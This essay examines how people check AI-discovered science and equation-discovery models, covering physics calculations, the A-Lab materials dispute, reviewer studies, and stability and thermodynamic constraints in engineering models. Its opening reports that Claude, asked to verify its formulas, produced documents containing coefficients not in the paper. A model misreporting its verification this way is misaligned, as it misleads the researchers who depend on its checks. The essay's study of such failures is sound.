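Schwartz also had to tell Claude which of his field's standard checks to run. For example, a prediction must not depend on an arbitrary energy scale that physicists introduce for convenience, and it must reduce to known results in simpler cases. Each check exposed mistakes in the equations or the code. Claude could run one in about five minutes but hadn't identified which ones were needed. When he only asked it to verify its formulas, it produced documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper.

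Schwartz also used other language models as checkers. GPT and Claude caught errors in each other's work, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had not managed to derive. But he found a few places where Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed the same terms.

Schwartz estimates that he spent 50 to 60 hours supervising, over 270 sessions and 110 drafts, and that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 500 to 900 hours, so this close supervision took about a tenth of the time. Stronger models have since replaced Opus 4.5. The account also comes from one person, and there is no count of the errors he didn't find.

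### The A-Lab's new materials

In the second case, the specialists checked the results after publication. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Its robots mix and heat powders, and its software chooses the recipes and interprets the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

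The A-Lab identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks. The software adjusted a model of the expected crystal until its calculated pattern matched the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the A-Lab's results compound by compound and concluded that none of the materials was new. Of the 36 compounds the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, 35 had at least one of four faults.

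| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted, when a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 |

The third fault concerns compositional disorder, which occurs in many crystals when two elements share the same set of positions at random. The database that supplied the A-Lab's targets contains only ordered structures, in which each element has its own positions. One target was Mg₃NiO₄, with magnesium and nickel in separate positions. That arrangement would produce an extra peak at about 21°, but the measured pattern doesn't have one.

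The spacing of the atoms also suggests a known material. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. In a random mixture of the two, the width changes in proportion to the nickel content. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203, which gives a nickel share of

(4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

A quarter of the metal atoms in the recipe were nickel, and the rest were magnesium. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the robots had made an ordinary mixture of nickel oxide and magnesium oxide, which chemists have studied for many years.

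Another compound, made of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, has ordered and disordered versions with almost identical diffraction patterns, so diffraction alone can't distinguish them. Leeman and colleagues therefore prefer the known version, which is related to a yellow pigment used in ancient Egypt.

They say the errors arose partly because the A-Lab's team looked for evidence that the predicted compound was present, but not for known compounds that would explain the same peaks. Their own analysis is also limited, since they recovered the measurements from published graphs and don't claim that their fits are the best possible.

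Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to early criticism in December 2023 with extra data. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. In the *Author Correction*, published about two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues state that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, and not necessarily new to science. They also re-analysed the patterns by hand and upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. The paper was originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, but its present title omits the word "novel".

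The correction therefore withdraws the claim of novelty but defends most of the identifications, which Leeman and colleagues had judged wrong. The two sides still disagree about what many of the powders contained. But the result that had attracted attention, dozens of new materials in 17 days, did not hold up when specialists checked it.

In a similar case, Microsoft's program MatterGen predicted a supposedly new compound, TaCr₂O₆, which chemists then made in a disordered form. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026) argues that the compound was already in MatterGen's training data.

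The A-Lab case is also evidence against relying on people. The paper had 16 human authors and passed peer review at *Nature*. Ordinary human work in this field also contains errors. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen (2026), in *Data integrity in materials science in the era of AI*, report errors in 20–30% of analyses that characterise materials. Speed makes the problem worse. The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, but people still have to verify and interpret the results.

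### Papers with planted errors

Researchers can measure how much reviewers miss by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report. Medical journals have run several such experiments. *Who reviews the reviewers?* (Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues, 1998) used an invented drug trial. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) used a real paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish, with weaknesses added. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) used three altered papers, and the table gives the result for the first of these.

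| Experiment | Reviewers | Major errors planted | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | about 3 |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | about 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 | 9 | 2.6 |

In the first experiment, 68% of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions. Schroter and colleagues also trained some of their reviewers, which made little difference.

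More reviewers would catch more errors. If each has a 30% chance of catching a given error, independently of the others, at least one of three reviewers will catch it 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). In practice, the second and third reviewers add less than this, because some errors are obvious and nearly everyone misses others.

These reviewers were volunteers who saw only the text. A scientist with the data and a reason to be careful might do much better. Every manuscript contained errors, so the experiments don't show how often reviewers would object to a sound paper. The reviewers therefore can't be compared on this point with the AI referees in the society of agents, which objected to most of the corrected drafts as well as most of the flawed ones.

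Tests on AI-written papers are less informative so far. The workshop review of Sakana's papers can't show whether people would notice faulty code, because Sakana's team had already checked the code. Other tests measure only whether people can recognise a machine's work. In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts with detectors and blinded human reviewers*, Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023) found that reviewers identified 68% of the generated abstracts and mistook 14% of the real ones for generated ones. The language model used in that study is now very old. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen report that experts can't reliably distinguish AI-generated microscope images from real ones either.

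### Experts who see the machine's answer first

Reviewers of a discovered model usually see the machine's answer before forming their own. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how this affects experts. 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of these ratings wrong.

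| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When given a wrong suggestion, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong in over half of these cases. The table somewhat overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column above what the radiologists would have scored alone. The most experienced group also had only five people. Rating an image takes far less time than examining a scientific model, so a careful reviewer of models may be harder to mislead. Still, the radiologists followed bad advice much as some of the water-wave agents followed a false hint.

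A different worry is that scientists won't notice they have anything to check. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. They start from the finding that people tend to mistake knowledge held by others, or by a tool, for their own. They describe three illusions that can result:

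- Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon deeply because a tool predicts it well.
- They may think they are exploring every possible explanation when they are exploring only those the tool can test.
- They may treat the tool as objective, although its training data and its makers' choices reflect particular points of view.

The glazed coffee cups illustrate the second illusion. The program could not include the draught from the window in any formula, because the table had no column for it, yet someone who watches it reject a million formulas may feel that it has tested every possibility.

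To the objection that scientists have always relied on instruments and colleagues they can't fully check, Messeri and Crockett reply that a community whose members use different methods has a better chance of exposing an error. That protection weakens if everyone adopts the same few tools. In a small example of this, all three language models missed the same terms in Schwartz's calculation. Messeri and Crockett's argument draws on psychology and studies of how science works, not on measurements of scientists who use AI, so it identifies a risk but doesn't show how common it is.

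### When the expert is wrong and the machine is right

Human checking also fails if the person rejects a correct answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. The best AI agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gave the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each.

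Astra's score was lower at first because the team had marked several more of its answers as wrong. When the team consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, all of those answers from Astra turned out to be right.

This is good evidence that a strong model can catch mistakes by people who know the subject very well. But other agents in the same test made errors that an expert would have spotted. For a problem in four-dimensional spacetime, for example, two of them used formulas from a published paper that hold only in five dimensions. Claude made a similar mistake with the central formula in Schwartz's project.

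Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere audited six collections of physics questions, with each question going to someone who knew its subfield. In the three collections drawn from public sources such as textbooks and examinations, the auditors examined 152 apparent mistakes by a language model and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. In another collection, written by experts in condensed matter physics, the auditors repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on it then rose from 61% to 87%.

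Some of the faults were in the automatic grading. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as (√6/18)·P, which is the same quantity. In the audit, experts therefore corrected a machine as well as other experts.

Both studies probably missed some errors. In *TheoPhysEval*, the experts had reason to look again only when Astra's answer differed from theirs, so they could have missed an error that Astra also made. For four of the six collections, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong, so they could find mistakes that lowered the model's score but not those that raised it. The auditors could also see the model's answers, which may have influenced some of their judgements.

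Still, the results suggest that people and machines can check each other well if their errors are unrelated. Suppose an expert's solutions are wrong 10% of the time and an agent's 2%. On 1,000 problems, only one of them would be wrong about 116 times, and both would be wrong about twice, so investigating every disagreement would uncover nearly all the errors. The calculation fails if the expert sees the agent's answer first and adopts it, or if the expert used an AI system to work out the reference solution, as some contributors to *TheoPhysEval* did.

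All this is much easier when the final answer can be checked. Chandra and colleagues point out that in physics research the calculation comes late, after someone has chosen a worthwhile question and turned it into a definite problem. In their experience, which they stress they can't quantify, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when the first proves too hard.

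### Twice as many submissions

Even a good reviewer needs time, and the number of papers is growing. In November 2026, the public list of submissions to the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 papers, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions. If total reviewing time stays the same, each paper will get about half as much.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, it has introduced experimental rules under which nobody may submit more than five papers, and each submission is public and carries the authors' names. Each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

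The video requirement addresses Messeri and Crockett's concern, because authors preparing an explanation may discover that they don't understand their own proof. It also puts some of the work on the people who create the extra papers. But a fluent explanation doesn't make a proof correct, and Schwartz's wrong formula looked natural even to him. The five-paper limit restricts only the most prolific authors, and submissions doubled despite it. It is too early to know whether the rules improve review quality.

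### Students check AutoDiscovery

Machines can also produce more hypotheses than anyone can follow up. The research institute Ai2 built AutoDiscovery, an agent that analyses a dataset, proposes and tests hypotheses, and ranks the results by how much the data differ from its model's predictions. This ranking is useful for finding neglected ideas, but it can also rank coincidences and faulty data highly.

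In spring 2026, ten teams of students at the University of Washington spent several weeks checking what AutoDiscovery found in data they had chosen. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes four of the projects. One team gave AutoDiscovery 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor. The students judged about half its hypotheses illogical and none worth pursuing. They attributed this to how AutoDiscovery measures surprise, which relies on expectations about real measurements. On real reactor data, it produced about 15 possible leads, which the students sorted by physical plausibility before comparing the strongest with published research.

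In another project, AutoDiscovery found that routine diagnostic tests on lithium-ion batteries might speed up their ageing. This was only a correlation, and a controlled experiment would be needed to show whether the tests caused the extra wear. Engineers may test failing batteries more often. A third team was building proteins that switch on under light, and could compare AutoDiscovery's best hypothesis with its own laboratory results. The hypothesis held for every design the team had tested.

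The students concluded that AutoDiscovery was most useful for suggesting ideas they might not have tested, and that it demanded more of the researcher. They could reject an illogical hypothesis by reading it, but had to look elsewhere for evidence about the plausible ones. The exercise didn't measure how many wrong hypotheses the students accepted, and the account comes from Ai2, which has an interest in AutoDiscovery's success. Ai2 also reported in its September 2026 newsletter that its system had found an unexpected signal in a much-studied cancer dataset, and that researchers at the health organisation Providence later confirmed it.

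### Conditions for useful human checking

Of the things that might help people catch errors, knowledge of the field has the most direct evidence. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists were the least swayed by wrong suggestions, and the A-Lab's critics recognised known materials because they were solid-state chemists. General scientific training is not enough to do this. A good physicist from another field would probably have seen nothing odd in the pattern for Mg₃NiO₄.

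A reviewer also needs access to the part of the work that contains the fault. Leeman and colleagues could challenge the A-Lab's interpretation using published graphs because the evidence against it was in the measured peaks. Someone who received only Schwartz's finished plot could not have known that Claude had left out a source of uncertainty. Finding that kind of fault requires the code and logs, which is also why Gemini did no better than chance at detecting procedural faults from papers alone.

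Reviewers should work out what they expect before they see the machine's answer. The Yale auditors had no official solutions for CritPt, one of the collections they audited, so they derived their own. Writing down a prediction before the new experiment, as in the six-step check of the vaccine box, serves a similar purpose. Having no stake in the result also helps, though Schwartz found serious faults in a paper he wanted to publish.

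Time is the hardest of these conditions to meet. At 55 hours per project and 2,000 working hours a year, one expert could supervise about 36 projects a year as closely as Schwartz supervised his. The society of agents produced 936 studies in twelve weeks, and supervising them all that closely would take one expert about 26 years. Most results from systems this fast will be checked much less closely, so a person's approval means little without a record of what they examined and for how long.

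## What engineering needs before it relies on a discovered model

How much checking a model needs depends on what people will do with it. Engineers use models to choose a shape, a load or a control signal, and that choice can take the system outside the range in which anyone tested the model.

A program that searches for the best design will tend to find the places where a model overestimates performance. For example, a wing's lift coefficient, a standard measure of lift, rises at small angles by about 0.11 for each degree that the wing tilts into the wind. Given wind-tunnel readings from 0° to 10°, a discovery program would return a straight line that fits very well. An optimisation program looking for the most lift would then pick the steepest angle allowed, say 25°, where the line predicts a coefficient of 2.75. But a real wing typically stalls at about 15°, when the air stops following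 its upper surface, and at 25° it produces less than half the predicted lift.

### Flow models that run off to infinity

A full simulation of air flowing past a wing is far too slow for a controller to use in flight. Engineers therefore describe the flow as an average plus a few fixed patterns, and model only how the strength of each pattern changes. SINDy can find equations for these strengths from data. But in simplified flow models the strengths often grow to infinity, although any physical flow stays bounded (Kaptanoglu, Callaham and colleagues, 2021, *Promoting global stability in data-driven models of quadratic nonlinear dynamics*).

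The equations for many flows contain only constant, linear and quadratic terms. The quadratic terms describe how the fluid carries its own motion along. Under many common conditions, they pass energy between patterns without creating or destroying any. Here is a made-up example with two patterns, whose strengths are x and y:

dx/dt = −x + xy

dy/dt = −y − x²

The energy (x² + y²)/2 changes at the rate x·(dx/dt) + y·(dy/dt). The quadratic terms contribute x²y and −x²y, which cancel. That leaves −x² − y², so friction drains the energy from any starting point.

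Now suppose that noise leads SINDy to keep one surplus term:

dy/dt = −y − x² + 0.1y²

If y stays between −1 and 1 in the readings, the surplus term is never more than a tenth of the friction term −y, so a test on held-out readings may not reveal it. But above y = 10, the surplus term is larger than the friction term. Starting from x = 0 and y = 12, y falls to 2 after 1.8 units of time under the true equations, but goes to infinity within that time under the fitted ones.

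An energy condition excludes the surplus term. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the strengths, and Qᵢⱼₖ is the coefficient of aⱼaₖ in the equation for aᵢ, then

Σ Qᵢⱼₖ aᵢaⱼaₖ = 0

for all values of the strengths. The surplus term adds 0.1y³ to this sum, so it fails. SINDy can enforce the condition exactly during the fit, because it amounts to a set of linear equations in the coefficients.

This condition alone doesn't keep a model bounded. *On Boundedness of Quadratic Dynamics with Energy-Preserving Nonlinearity* (Liao, Hemati and Seiler, 2025) analyses two-variable systems that satisfy it and still grow without bound. In the example, changing the second equation to dy/dt = 0.1y − x² leaves the quadratic terms balanced, but once y is negative, both terms on the right make it more negative.

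The linear terms must therefore remove energy whenever the motion is strong. A theorem by Michael Schlegel and Bernd Noack tests for this by measuring energy from a well-chosen point instead of from zero. The Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, show why the choice matters:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = 28x − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Measured from zero, the rate of change of the energy contains the term 38xy, which can be large and positive. Measured from the point where x and y are zero and z is 38, with w = z − 38, the rate is

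−10x² − y² − (8/3)w² − 101w

Only the last term can be positive, and the squares outweigh it far from the chosen point. Every trajectory therefore enters a ball around that point and stays there.

Kaptanoglu and colleagues built this test into a version of SINDy that searches for the coefficients and the point together. They tried it on noisy simulated data from the Lorenz equations. Most models from ordinary SINDy diverged. Models that met only the energy condition mostly stayed bounded, but many wrongly came to rest. Models from the new version stayed bounded and followed the correct pattern of motion.

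A guarantee that a model's output will stay bounded can be too loose to use. For a model of atmospheric oscillations, the bound was about 600 times the typical size of the training data. A bound that loose on the load would not help engineers design a wing. *Data-driven nonlinear aerodynamics models with certifiably optimal boundedness properties* (Hemati, 2025) addresses this by computing the model with the tightest bound, and applies the method to air separating from an aerofoil.

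It may also be impossible to guarantee that a model stays bounded. For the wake behind a cylinder, Kaptanoglu and colleagues found a provably bounded five-pattern model, but no accurate nine-pattern model that passed the test for boundedness. They started their best nine-pattern models from many random points and none diverged, which is encouraging but covers only the points they tried.

A model that fails the test may still be bounded. Researchers had believed that, apart from some special cases, every bounded model of this kind would at least reach the borderline of passing. Liao and colleagues disproved this with a three-variable system that always settles to zero but falls short of the borderline for every choice of point. An engineer can rely on a pass, but after a failure needs another way to prove that the model is bounded.

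Fluid entering and leaving the region can also break the energy condition slightly. Peng, Kaptanoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Local stability guarantees for data-driven quadratically nonlinear models*, show that the guarantee then holds only within a certain distance of the chosen point. When that point is a steady state of the model, the distance is

3|λ|/ε

where |λ| is the weakest rate of friction and ε measures how far the quadratic terms break the condition. In the two-pattern example, |λ| is 1 and the surplus term makes ε equal to 0.3, which gives 10. That is exactly where y started to run away. Halving the violation would double the safe distance. Peng and colleagues also find evidence that small errors in the coefficients can easily destroy such guarantees.

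### Keeping a controller within safe limits

A predictive controller uses a model to forecast the next few moments, chooses the control signals with the best predicted outcome, applies the first signal and then repeats the calculation. Researchers are developing discovered models for this purpose, as in *WSINDy for Model Predictive Control with Applications to Fusion, Drones, and Chaos* (2026).

*Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) adds a safety margin based on the model's error. The controller surrounds its planned path with a "tube" wide enough to contain the effects of that error and of outside disturbances, and tightens its limits to leave room for the tube. On a standard chaotic system, SINDy recovered all 11 coefficients from 1,500 samples with an error below 0.0001. The system stayed inside the tube for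 all 20,000 controlled steps, and the control signal never exceeded 70% of its limit.

This is a good way to prevent the wing problem, but the test was easy because the correct equations were known. On a real machine, engineers would have to estimate the model's error from measurements, and the estimate would have to hold everywhere the tube might reach.

### Material laws that create energy

A material law describes how strongly a material resists deformation. Engineers use it in finite element simulations, which divide a part into small pieces and calculate the forces on each one. Laboratory tests usually pull or squeeze a sample in a few simple ways, but the material may deform in ways that no test covered near a hole or a corner.

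Suppose a program finds separate formulas for the forces, in newtons, that stretch a rubber sheet in two directions:

F₁ = 100a + 30b

F₂ = 10a + 100b

Here a and b are the extensions in metres. Someone stretches the sheet by 10 cm in the first direction, then by 10 cm in the second, and releases it in the same order.

| Step | Work done on the sheet (joules) |
|---|---|
| Stretch in the first direction | 0.5 |
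| Stretch in the second direction | 0.6 |
| Release in the first direction | −0.8 |
| Release in the second direction | −0.5 |

The sheet is back in its original shape, but it has released 1.3 joules after absorbing 1.1. A simulation that uses such a law could show an engine mount amplifying vibrations that a real one would damp.

The fault is that the 30 and the 10 differ. A stored energy exists only if F₁ changes with b at the same rate as F₂ changes with a. People make this kind of mistake too. *On the thermodynamics of pseudo-elastic material models to reproduce the Mullins effect* (2014) uses a similar symmetry condition to examine hand-written laws for rubber that softens after its first stretch.

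The simplest remedy is to search for a formula for the stored energy and calculate the forces from it. In *Automated Data-Driven Discovery of Material Models Based on Symbolic Regression* (2024), for example, the program generates an energy formula for human brain tissue, differentiates it, and compares the resulting stresses with measurements. A material modeled this way cannot release more energy over a closed cycle than it absorbed.

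Many materials also turn some of the work into heat. The second law of thermodynamics then requires

D = σ·(dε/dt) − dψ/dt ≥ 0

where σ is the stress, ε is the strain (the relative deformation) and ψ is the stored energy. D is therefore the rate of work minus the rate at which the stored energy grows. If D were negative, the material would supply energy it never had.

EUCLID, a system that discovers material laws by sparse regression, meets this condition by restricting the form of its models. *Automated discovery of generalized standard material models with EUCLID* (Flaschel, Kumar and De Lorenzis, 2022) describes a material with two functions, the stored energy and a dissipation potential that depends on how fast the material deforms. Both must be zero at rest, never negative, and convex, which means that they never curve downwards.

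In a shock absorber, for example, the force is the slope of the dissipation potential at speed v, and energy turns into heat at a rate equal to the force times v. If the potential is convex with its lowest point at v = 0, it slopes upwards for positive v and downwards for negative v, so that rate is never negative. The formula F = v − 0.1v³ may fit tests at low speeds, but at v = 4 it gives a force of −2.4, which would push the wheel along instead of resisting it.

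Checking a finished law against a physical condition is weaker than building the condition into the law. *A Physics-Informed Data-Driven Discovery for Constitutive Modeling* (2025) reports that the energy loss in its model of a soft material stayed non-negative throughout loading cycles lasting from one second to three minutes, but that result does not cover other cycles.

### Negative stiffness in a rubber strip

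A law can come from a stored energy and still make a material weaker the further it stretches. Let λ be the length of a rubber strip divided by its original length, and let

I = λ² + 2/λ − 3

which is a standard measure of the deformation when rubber stretches in one direction. Suppose the search returns the energy 0.2I − 0.01I², in megajoules per cubic metre. Differentiating with respect to λ gives the stress in megapascals:

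P = (0.2 − 0.02I)·(2λ − 2/λ²)

The table compares it with the stress from the simpler energy 0.17I.

| Stretch λ | Energy 0.2I − 0.01I² | Energy 0.17I |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 4 | −0.55 | 1.34 |

Until the strip reaches twice its original length, the two laws differ by less than 20%, and the first might fit the readings better. Beyond a stretch of about 2.2, the first law predicts that the strip's resistance falls as it stretches further (negative stiffness), and at a stretch of 4 that the strip pushes outwards. A finite element simulation may fail to reach an answer at that point, which at least warns the engineer, unlike a plausible but wrong answer.

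The negative coefficient causes the trouble by making the energy curve bend downwards. EUCLID can prevent this by allowing only non-negative coefficients. Here, that rule would remove the −0.01I² term, and the refitted law would be close to 0.17I. *Discovery of Hyperelastic Constitutive Laws from Experimental Data with EUCLID* (Abbasi, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) used the same rule with a library of 521 candidate terms in tests on natural rubber.

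Such rules are stricter than necessary. Abbasi and colleagues note that non-negative coefficients are sufficient for stability but not necessary, so EUCLID may reject some sound laws. *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025) points out that some non-convex dissipation potentials also satisfy the second law. Engineers will often accept a slightly worse fit if the model is guaranteed to be stable or to satisfy the second law.

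In *Engineering-Oriented Symbolic Regression*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2026) instead penalise downward curvature at sample points. They warn that small faulty regions can remain between those points, so a language model then reviews the best formulas and favours terms whose shape guarantees convexity. One such term, A/(B − I₁) with positive A and B, curves upwards for every I₁ below B. The discovered law gave a solution in a simulation of severe sideways compression where a standard hand-written law for rubber failed numerically.

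### Verification, validation and the standards

Engineers use "verification" to mean checking that the computer solves the equations correctly, and "validation" to mean checking that the equations describe the real system well enough for the intended use. (This verification is narrower than the work of a verifier, which may test a claim against the world.) An engineer could verify the rubber strip simulation by dividing the strip into smaller pieces and confirming that the answer hardly changes, but the faulty law might pass that check. To validate the law, someone would have to stretch real rubber to three times its length.

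The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes separate standards for different fields, including V&V 10 for solid mechanics, V&V 20 for fluid flow and heat transfer, and V&V 40 for medical devices. V&V 20 includes a numerical method for validation. Suppose a simulation predicts a pipe temperature of 84 °C and a thermometer reads 80 °C. If the uncertainties are 1 °C from the numerical solution, 2 °C from the inputs and 2 °C from the thermometer, the combined uncertainty is

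√(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3 °C

The model's own error is then about 4 ± 3 °C. This estimate applies to the tested conditions, and using the model under other conditions requires a separate argument.

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, rates a model's credibility on factors including verification, validation and the quality of input data. It also requires explicit warnings to decision-makers when someone uses a model outside its stated limits. NASA wrote the standard after losing the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003.

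In that accident, a block of foam struck the wing during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a program that used a formula fitted to impact tests with pieces hundreds of times smaller. Crater predicted that the foam could break through the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the prediction, partly because the program had overestimated damage in earlier tests. The foam had actually hit the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material.

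The Columbia accident shows that an organisation can misuse a fitted formula outside its range, even when experts are present and know the range has been exceeded. It is not an example of a discovered equation causing harm, because people wrote Crater's formula. The diverging flow models described above failed only in computer simulations.

### Aviation rules and signatures

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and to show that their data cover it. For the wing formula, this domain would stop at 10° unless someone supplied readings from steeper angles.

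In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. A discovered equation with fixed coefficients resembles the first kind. If a programmer writes it into ordinary flight software, established methods can verify that the code calculates the equation correctly, but they don't validate the equation itself.

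Engineers usually sign for a whole design, not for each equation in it. The US Federal Aviation Administration can authorise an outside engineer to sign a statement that particular design data comply with the safety rules. US states generally require a licensed engineer to sign and seal the plans for public structures. An engineer who signs a design that depends on a discovered equation therefore needs an approval record like the one for the vaccine box, and should have to sign again before anyone uses the design beyond the approved range.

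### Readable equations and neural networks

Supporters of equation discovery argue that a short equation is easier to certify than a neural network because an engineer can read it and prove things about it. For example, an engineer can see the negative stiffness from the sign of the −0.01I² term, without running a test. Vinuesa, Cinnella and colleagues similarly warn in *Decoding complexity through machine learning is redefining scientific discovery* that opaque models are harder to adopt in critical scientific applications.

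A readable law need not be less accurate. In *Benchmarking data-driven material models on the classic Treloar dataset*, Holthusen, Flaschel and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on rubber measurements from 1944. They fitted the laws to stretching in one direction and equally in two directions, then tested them on a third kind of deformation, pure shear.

| Method | Parameters | R² on pure shear (1 is perfect) |
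|---|---|---|
| EUCLID | 4 | 0.9978 |
| Physics-augmented neural network | 371 | 0.9977 |

This is only one well-behaved rubber, however, and a more complicated material might need a longer formula.

The case for readable equations also has limits. A model doesn't have to be readable to have a guarantee, because developers can build physical conditions into a neural network, as they did for the one in the table. And some readable formulas are hard to prove safe. *A Physics-Augmented Machine Learning Constitutive Model for Damage in Solids* (2025) notes that verifying that the stored energy is never negative is difficult even for hand-written material laws. Kaptanoglu and colleagues could not prove that the nine-pattern wake models stay bounded, even though those models were written out in full.

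Reading an equation also can't reveal physics it leaves out. The straight line for the wing's lift has a single coefficient, and nothing in it indicates that the wing will stall.

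## What biology and medicine need before they rely on a discovered model

In the 1990s, researchers compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

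The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die made no sense to doctors, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But they could explain why the records showed this pattern. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used the rule to send asthma patients home would have removed the treatment that kept their death rate low.

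Held-out data could not expose the problem, because the held-out patients had received the same care. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care, 15% would die if treated at home, and 11% of other patients die. A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients will test well on any number of further records from these hospitals. But the decision depends on the 15% figure, which the data do not contain.

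A neural network was the most accurate method. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still chose logistic regression. They could have corrected the network's mistake about asthma, but they had no way to inspect it for similar mistakes nobody had thought of.

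Caruana and colleagues later analysed the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor, so doctors can inspect and change the curves. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. The curves again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. A doctor can delete the asthma curve, but the model then adds no risk for asthma. Estimating the true risk would require data on asthma patients who did not get intensive care, or knowledge from outside the records.

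### Fewer laws, noisier data and slower tests

An engineer can reject a model that predicts rubber can create energy without testing any rubber. Biology obeys the same physics, and the atoms in a chemical reaction must balance, but conservation laws rarely settle the questions biologists ask. For example, no law of physics determines how much asthma should change a patient's risk. Many biological rules also have exceptions, and the microbes that grow above 100 °C are exceptions to the growth rules in the *E. coli* benchmark.

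The data are also harder to use. Patients differ in ways nobody records, and doctors choose treatments according to how ill people are, so treatment and outcome are confounded. A laboratory can randomise cells or mice, but each experiment takes days to months, and a clinical trial can take years. Zitnik describes the feedback AI systems get from such tests as sparse, delayed and noisy. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several systems, but Zitnik considers the evidence for a full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, still often anecdotal.

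### From an equation to an experiment on cells

One system has gone most of the way round that loop. Saveliev, Holt and colleagues describe it in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, and call it IGSR. It builds equations of the form

f(x) = w₁ψ₁(x) + w₂ψ₂(x) + …

where each ψ is a term such as a logarithm or a product of two measurements, and each w is its weight. A language model proposes about ten terms in the first round and about five in each later one. Its prompt describes the variables and lists the terms that earlier rounds kept or dropped. The program fits the weights by least squares, then gives each term an influence score:

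Δ = (error without the term) − (error with all the terms)

It calculates both errors on validation data, which it didn't use to fit the weights, and leaves the other weights unchanged when it removes a term. It normally keeps the six highest-scoring terms. It also explores several lines of proposals at once and spends more time on the ones that have worked best.

In a simulated lung-cancer problem, removing the product of tumour volume and radiotherapy dose raised the error for tumour growth from about 0.01 to 197. Removing the product of the two treatment doses raised it by 0.00002. The language model may propose both terms, but it plays no part in choosing which to keep.

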